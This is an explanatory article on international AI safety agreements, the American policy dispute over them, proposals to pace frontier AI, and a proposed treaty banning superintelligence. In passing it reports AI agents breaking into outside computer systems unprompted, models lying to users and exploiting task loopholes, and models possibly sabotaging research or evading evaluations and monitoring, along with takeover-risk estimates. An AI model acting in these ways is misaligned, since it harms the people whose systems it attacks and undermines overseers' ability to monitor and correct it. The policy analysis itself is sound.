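# International agreements on AI safety and the American dispute over whether to pursue them

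## What an international agreement on AI safety would be, and what exists

An international agreement on AI safety is an arrangement in which governments accept common rules or practices to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Several exist, nearly all of them without legal force, and Americans disagree about whether their country should seek more. On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a technology he called "almost completely good" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Eleven days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked Congress for a legal speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also repeated that he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China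 on safety. The two men disagree about whether any government should slow AI companies down, but they agree on some other points. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he applauds Trump's government for setting up a hotline with Beijing for AI incidents.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, and the work of building them. These models write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly act as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers without a person directing each step. Because the frontier moves, a law or treaty needs a test for which models it covers. Drafters often use compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. People already disagree about where to set the threshold. David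 Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for 10²⁵ FLOP. A Korean opinion article that takes his side, OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, puts the training of current frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. According to the article, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover many small firms, while one of 10²⁷ would still cover the leading companies.

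Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people across most cognitive tasks. The word has become confusing because Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that he suggested the name at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, saying that "artificial" can make the technology sound unreal. So when Trump refuses to let anyone "stifle SI", he means AI in general, whereas Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who proposes to outlaw superintelligence, means systems too powerful for people to control.

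Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In its full form, no human takes part. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process was starting to happen across the industry and, if left unchecked, could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind had also just credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. These are the companies' own accounts, and they describe a partial version in which people are still in charge of the research.

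### Five kinds of agreement

Proposals for international agreements on AI safety differ most in how much they require of a state. From least to most demanding, they include shared science, incident warnings, common testing standards, limits on the pace of AI development, and an outright ban. Any state that joins an agreement gives something up, and under the more demanding ones it must also convince the other members that it is complying.

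In an agreement on shared science, governments nominate experts and accept a common account of what AI systems can do and how good the evidence of harm is. The International AI Safety Report is the best-known example. One edition drew on 100 experts across 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations and did not recommend policy, according to Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. A government gives up very little apart from the freedom to dispute findings it has endorsed, and it does not have to prove compliance. The benefit may still be considerable. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that international agreements cannot proceed until states share a basic assessment of the risk.

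Incident warnings are a somewhat more demanding commitment. A government promises to tell others when an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm beyond its borders. One incident that might qualify is the breach of an Australian government portal, which Hürriyet Daily News mentions among the websites that OpenAI's agents hacked into. The government that gives the warning has to admit a failure, and may expose a weakness that a rival could use. The recipient can check a warning by looking for the problem, but if it hears nothing, it cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other government chose not to report it.

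Under common testing standards, states require their developers to run agreed tests before a model goes into use, protect it from theft and report the results. Each state gives up some discretion over its own companies and has to show that they tested the real model and reported the results honestly. Checking this can require access to the model, and Chatham House holds that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to training processes or to confidential model weights (a model's trained parameters). In a weaker version, each government tests its own companies' models by shared methods and tells the others what it found. This avoids the access problem and makes the results comparable, but the other governments have to take them on trust. Amodei's embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-level access to a company, would supply better evidence. He likens them to the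 supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank supervisor answers to the bank's own government, and admitting another country's supervisor would be a far larger concession.

Rules on AI development can be divided into safety standards, which include testing rules, and limits. A safety standard governs how developers test, secure or report on a model, but does not restrict how capable the model may be. A limit caps, delays or forbids some development whatever the safeguards. For example, Amodei's proposal includes a waiting period during which a company could not use a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives its possible length as 60 to 90 days. The wait would be no shorter for a company with flawless test results. In practice the distinction can be less clear,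 since a regulator with the power to block unsafe models could delay one for longer than 90 days. But a developer could end that delay by fixing the model, which would not shorten the waiting period. The distinction also matters politically, because a person can consistently want strict standards and no limits.

A state that accepts a limit on pace gives up speed, which matters more the closer the race is. Amodei, explaining why Anthropic had put off training its next generation of models, called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A limit also changes what a government has to prove. A testing standard requires it to show what its companies have done, while a limit requires it to show that nobody in the country, in company or military laboratories, trained a model above the cap or set a new model to work on its successor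 before the waiting period ran out.

A ban is the most demanding kind of agreement. Each state gives up a technology entirely, including any medical, economic or military gains it might have brought, and must convince the other parties for as long as the ban lasts that no one on its territory is building it. The parties would also need to define the banned technology before it exists. A bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would permanently prohibit superintelligence, but it would bind only the United States. Supporters of "red lines" want agreement on a narrower set of prohibitions. In a keynote reported by Communications of the ACM, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that "certain systems should not be built or deployed" and that politicians should work towards agreements on the boundaries.

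### Treaties, declarations and pledges

How binding an agreement is does not depend on how much it requires. A treaty creates obligations in international law for the states that ratify it. Under the American constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though presidents also enter binding agreements by other routes. A political declaration records what governments say they intend to do. A government that ignores one breaks no law and suffers at most some damage to its reputation.

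Company pledges are even less binding, because the company that makes a pledge can usually change it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for its new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei describes the waiting period as an experiment and says it may get longer, but no law prevents Anthropic from shortening it.

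A treaty binds states, and it applies to private laboratories only when a state turns it into domestic rules. Congress could pass Amodei's speed limit without any foreign government's agreement, but the limit would not apply to Chinese companies.

International commitments on AI safety are seldom both strict and legally binding. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The promise has no legal force, but few governments have signed anything as strict.

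### The four summits

Most of what governments have agreed on AI safety comes from a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and China both signed, and the signatories acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union issued another declaration alongside promises from companies. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* says that at both meetings governments and companies agreed broadly to address the risks but avoided binding rules.

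The American position changed with the presidency. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence", while China backed it, DW (2025) reported. It had 61 signatories, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The statement was a mild one that called for AI to be open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, "taking into account international frameworks for all". Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

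The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration a year after refusing to sign in Paris. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* lists China, the European Union and every G7 country among the endorsers, and finds the American signature noteworthy given the earlier refusal.

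The American position on global governance stayed the same despite the signature. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In the official text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he credited Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as telling the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The official White House summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), also lists this rejection among his themes. According to Brookings, Kratsios did call regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a necessity, but he meant a national framework that the administration was working out with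 Congress.

A government that rejects global governance could sign the New Delhi declaration without giving anything up. Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The participants undertake to respect national sovereignty, describe several of their new initiatives as voluntary or non-binding, and in the passage on security recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies "that enable innovation". The United States therefore most likely signed in New Delhi after refusing in Paris because India offered a text it found more agreeable. The language on inclusion and sustainability may also have contributed to the Paris refusal, and Kratsios's remarks do not settle the point.

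### Scientists, testers and the United Nations

The International AI Safety Report shows the American retreat more clearly, because backing it requires so little. The United States backed the first edition, published in January 2025, but not the second, which appeared in early February 2026 with the support of 30 countries and international organisations, including China and Britain. The account of the refusal comes from Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the work. He told the magazine TIME that the Americans had commented on earlier versions but "declined to sign the final version". *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, an opinion newsletter (equitablefutures, 2026), quotes that interview and infers that Washington wants no constraint on its companies. That inference goes further than the evidence, since TIME reported that it was unclear whether the United States objected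 to the content or to international commitments in general, at a time when it was also leaving the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. TIME considered the move largely symbolic because the report does not depend on American support, while Bengio said that the wider the consensus on the risks, the better.

Cooperation on testing has survived better, under a different name. After Seoul, governments with public institutes for testing AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The members work on the science of evaluation and have no power to make a company submit to a test. The Trump administration disliked the term "AI safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and centred its mission on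 American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still includes the United States, along with eight other countries and the European Union. The administration has also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to propose joint work on catastrophic risk or cybersecurity without calling it AI safety.

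The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In its first report, presented in the summer of 2026, the panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel makes no policy recommendations and leaves out military AI, which the co-chairs hoped would keep its work from becoming politicised, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments and others discuss the subject. The United States took part in the summer's proceedings at working level, with a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.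 Chatham House credits the UN with keeping a conversation going, but points out that it cannot override states and that its habit of consensus pulls texts towards the least that all members will accept.

The one binding treaty on this list comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union and has more members. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, under President Joe Biden, signed it that day. A state must ratify a treaty, not only sign it, to be bound to carry it out. States that ratify this one must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They do not have to apply it to national security activities. The convention also mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, so it would have little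 effect on a company training a frontier model.

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Legal force | What it provides | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 signatories, including China | None | Shared view of the risks | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration and company commitments | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 16 companies | None | Common aims; voluntary safety thresholds | Signed |
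| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | States that ratify | Binding | Human rights standards for the use of AI | Signed in 2024 |
| Network of AI institutes | Since November 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | None | Common testing methods | Member |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 61 signatories, including China | None | General principles | Declined |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | February 2026 | 30 countries and organisations | None | Shared science | Withheld support |
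| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | None | General principles; voluntary initiatives | Signed |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Created August 2025; first report summer 2026 | 40 experts; UN member states | None | Shared science; discussion | Took part at working level |

None of these instruments limits the pace of AI development or forbids superintelligence. Chatham House does not expect this to change soon, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China will not open its laboratories to inspectors. It thinks an effective system may emerge only after a crisis has made inaction the worse choice. It also says the rivalry has brought discussion of global AI governance to a standstill, which looks too strong now that Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident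 channel. Its prediction about crises has held up better, since the two governments announced the channel in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems.

American opposition to global governance has never extended to every agreement about AI. Four days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. China is not a party. The declaration sets no limits on how far or how fast anyone may develop the technology.

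## The case for slowing the most advanced AI through law and agreement

Pacing means deliberately slowing improvements in frontier AI's capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Its supporters want governments to limit how fast frontier AI improves, which the existing instruments do not do. They reason that AI systems now do a large part of the work of building their successors, so capabilities grow faster than before, while safety work has not sped up to match. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so the companies have to slow down together. Governments have to require this by law because a single defector can undo a voluntary arrangement.

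The claim about speed has some outside support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Amodei bases the claim that safety lags mainly on the summer's incidents, in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI says it lost ground by slowing alone when it paused training of its most capable models in September, and it gives this as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

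People who favour slowing down disagree about whether a company must wait for the others. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces posts from both sides. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, describes the American companies as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies that the danger has grown too large for that description to fit. He argues that if continuing is bad enough for the company itself, it should stop regardless of what the others do, and that its stopping makes it easier for them to follow. thezvi was not yet convinced, but was less sure than two weeks earlier. Most of the plans below are based on Hammond's view.

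### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to back international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask anyone to slow development yet.

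That makes it easier to sign, and the signers' views differ widely. Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at about 40 percent, though he calls his numbers "very approximate vibes". He would use the extra time to build up independent auditing, study individual cases of AI misbehaviour and learn far more about what happens inside the models. The thousand signatures are good evidence that people in the industry want the option of slowing down, but little evidence of how much slowing they want.

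### Amodei's three steps

Amodei was late to support pacing. In June 2026, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI was advancing much faster than legislation and proposed testing as the remedy. He wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He added that more aggressive regulation might become necessary later, and by September he thought it had.

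Amodei's September essay also explains why he had not joined earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, he writes, nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment (whether a model's aims match what its developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also wants companies to use the time to tighten their monitoring and the sealed environments where they test agents, improve interpretability (methods for finding out what happens inside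 a model), and design evaluations that a powerful model cannot evade.

The plan begins with embedded evaluators, because every later commitment depends on someone being able to check it. The evaluators would have continuing access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish what they found, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported it. Six METR researchers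 have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The companies would need the government's help even before any new statute, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei suggests limited exemptions for safety cooperation. Hammond proposes using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies and give them a defence against antitrust suits. His consortium would fund independent evaluations, share security practices and run a protocol for coordinated delays.

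In the last, global step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while guarding against secret non-compliance. Amodei says that the steps need not come strictly in this order and that some may be much harder than others.

Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on their concerns on 23 September. The Associated Press covered the session under the headline *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Altman repeated his message there that people must stay in control, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The United States and China, the two governments whose cooperation the plan needs most, have permanent seats on the council and both had delegations in the audience, though the briefing did not commit either of them to anything.

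### The November principles

The second essay outlines American legislation based on the plan. The law would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Three of the outline's five principles are safety standards. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, whereas current practice concentrates on public release. They would also disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

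Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that, under the testing principle, the government should be able to block a model's commercial release, training or internal use when the model poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. The power to stop internal work matters because a company can use a model to speed up its own research long before any customer sees it.

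The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write data-filtering code and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. The other end is full self-improvement, with no human taking part, which he considers dangerous. He wants a rule that sets a limit before that point, and suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for any significantly more capable model. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and safety work would be exempt.

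The fifth principle is to limit the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Lawmakers could do this by capping the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers the second approach but proposes no figures. He would have a qualified agency, such as the Commerce Department's CAISI, set the thresholds.

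Thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that the federal law would set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas, and that companies that obeyed it could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness. Amodei wants Congress to pass all this alongside tighter export controls on chips, a block on Chinese remote access to data centres and better protection against theft of model weights, so that American companies can slow down without China taking the lead.

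Anthropic has started to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. Its 14-day waiting period applies to any model that advances the frontier, but rules out only research meant to make future models more capable. It also put off pretraining its next model, which it had planned to begin in November, until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research on new models continues.

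### How a waiting period slows the loop

A waiting period requires a company to wait after finishing a model before using it to develop the next one. Without this delay, the company can have the model write code and run experiments for its successor the same day it is finished. The better the model, the sooner its successor arrives, and that successor then speeds up work on the next. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

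Suppose each generation takes 120 days to build, and work on it cannot start until the wait ends. The company finishes a model on day 0.

| Waiting period | Length of one cycle | Increase | Third successor finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | None | Day 360 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 12 percent | Day 402 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50 percent | Day 540 |
| 90 days | 210 days | 75 percent | Day 630 |

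A fixed waiting period between generations of AI has a greater proportional effect when self-improvement is faster. If AI help cut the time needed to develop a generation to 30 days, a 14-day wait would add 47 percent to each cycle and a 90-day wait would make it four times as long. This could widen the rule's appeal. AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, observes that people who doubt that self-improvement will ever be rapid should expect a waiting period to impose little burden.

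But the table overstates the delay, because the company's researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for this by running the proposal through AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. Eli Lifland, a member of the AI Futures team, reached similar results for somewhat earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's 14 days, the estimated delays are about two weeks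 and four weeks, respectively.

These estimates are less independent than they look, because both come from the same group's model, and Lifland stresses that his are medians of wide distributions. But even though he generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027, his result falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. To reach that, a wait of the proposed length would have to be combined with other measures, or the agency would have to use its power to extend it.

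The delay to Anthropic's pretraining has even less effect on speed, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland estimates the effect at two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The main benefit of those six weeks is probably the security work. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, and better security makes its next model harder to steal.

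### Other ways to set the pace

AI Futures Project published its own proposals about a week after the employees' letter and called them tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training.

A milder version would reserve, for example, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The group therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with some exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

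A third proposal, a longer version of Amodei's wait, would let companies use a model to help with AI research only nine months or more after it finished training. This would slow the loop and delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would also get each model before the company's own researchers, who now get it first.

The most ambitious proposal is to regulate risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap that chance, for example at 1 percent a month. If three companies each operated at that limit for 18 months, the chance of a takeover would be about 42 percent. The group acknowledges that the limit is high, and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic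 failure in a billion flight hours. It chose 1 percent because, in its illustrative example, the chance of takeover is 75 percent if development continues at full speed, and the United States could reduce it only to roughly 40 percent while staying ahead of China.

In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose a limit on how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. They would raise the limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Amodei wants to slow down until developers can make their systems safe, but OpenAI's limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might not be able to control something far beyond their understanding.

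OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They would first have to show that people can still reliably monitor what a model does. The company suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the right answer a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI will publish its own progress on the measure, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

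### Who decides, what triggers a slowdown, and whether China comes first

| Plan | Who decides | What triggers a slowdown | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Governments, with American support | Left for later | An international effort from the start |
| AI Futures Project, July | The American government, with outside auditors | Roughly, AI that can fully automate software engineering | Need not join first; agreement as early as possible |
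| Amodei, November | Congress and a qualified agency | Each significantly more capable model; thresholds passed without matching safeguards | Need not join first; export controls stay |
| OpenAI, November | Developers, through shared standards | Capability thresholds | An appeal to every frontier developer |
| Lifland, December | The American government, then an international agreement | Immediate pause | Negotiation during the pause |

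Amodei has been the most specific about who would enforce the rules. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

People who agree on slowing advanced AI disagree about what should trigger the slowdown. A compute cap is easy to check, and an official cannot easily misuse it to punish a company he dislikes. But AI Futures Project pointed out in July that a constant cap gains most of its time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. Thresholds tied to safeguards slow a company only when the danger justifies it and reward it for choosing safer methods, but somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and companies will press for a favourable answer. The group thought then that a good version of this risk-based approach would be ideal, though hard to carry out.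 By December Lifland was arguing against Amodei that compute caps are the better choice for now. Lifland has the stronger case in the short run, because there is little agreement on how to measure these risks and Amodei's thresholds depend on a science of risk assessment that the extra time is partly meant to produce.

None of these plans requires Chinese participation to start. AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and by adopting American methods, so an American slowdown would slow them too. On these figures, slowing down at home would gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. The United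 States could also speed up again if China came close. Hammond would likewise solve the problem among American companies first and turn to China afterwards.

### Trust in the companies, and the size of the delay

For much of the present slowdown, the public has only the companies' word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's newsletter, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company's October share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The 14-day rule also relies on trusting Anthropic, which decides what research is exempt as safety work. Critics add that the proposed law would entrench the companies that helped design it.

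Amodei agrees with much of this. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because the "defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. He proposes embedded evaluators and mandatory tests to check on companies. This is a sound but partial answer, because a law can still leave companies a lot of discretion. thezvi, who supports the proposals, doubts that any reporting requirement could be written so that a determined company couldn't game it. He says that Anthropic itself has written one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it actually follows. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

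Other critics consider the whole approach too weak. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

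Lifland makes a version of this objection because he does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. If the work takes many years, the American lead over China is too short to allow a long enough slowdown, and an international agreement becomes necessary. He would therefore pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

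Amodei replies that the risk depends on how carefully companies train, examine and restrain their models, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The law Amodei outlines could also be stricter than it appears from the initial numbers, because the agency could lengthen the waiting period, and a model blocked at a threshold would stay blocked until its safeguards improved, however long that took. The law's strength therefore depends mostly on thresholds that nobody has set yet.

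The reply is less developed on the scientific point. thezvi complains that Amodei gives no reasons for his claim that AI can be made safe and doesn't say how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first would not count against such a pause, so he would have to defend continuing on the basis of AI's benefits and his confidence that it can be made safe.

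## The case for an international ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want governments to prohibit its development worldwide, either permanently or until researchers know how to build it safely. They accept much of the case for pacing, but believe a slowdown of months or a few years would be too short. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty for such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the text article by article, with a commentary on each.

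### The four premises

The argument starts from the claim that superintelligence may arrive soon. Scher and colleagues observe that in five years AI went from systems that could not hold a conversation to models that solve hard exam questions. They cite experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033, after which AI systems might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Supporters of pacing share this premise, since Amodei's speed limit would be pointless if rapid self-improvement were remote. METR's finding about Anthropic's models has strengthened the premise since the draft appeared.

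Supporters of a ban also hold that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. Developers train a model through an automated process that adjusts its hundreds of billions or trillions of weights until it performs well, instead of writing the rules it follows. Nobody can tell with certainty from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to stop them. Supporters argue that if developers cannot prevent this, they are unlikely to solve the harder problem of aligning a system more capable than they are.

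Supporters of pacing disagree on this point. Amodei accepts that today's models misbehave, but he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger, partly because AI could speed up safety work. Scher and colleagues reply that an early model may be too weak to solve the alignment problem, while one strong enough may already be dangerous, and that researchers would need good grounds to trust its answers. The summer's incidents show that present methods of control are poor, which helps the case for a ban, but they are little guide to how long better methods would take to develop.

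The third premise is that nobody could undo a failure. Humanity could probably survive an economic crisis or even a war caused by AI, but it would get no second chance against a system able to disempower people permanently. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, so he and the supporters of a ban disagree less about the stakes than about what research can achieve.

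Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely accidents. But a high risk does not by itself favour a ban over pacing. Suppose development at full speed carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If two years of safety work cut that to 1 percent, decades of further delay could remove at most one more percentage point. A long ban could reduce the risk much more if those two years cut it only to 18 percent.

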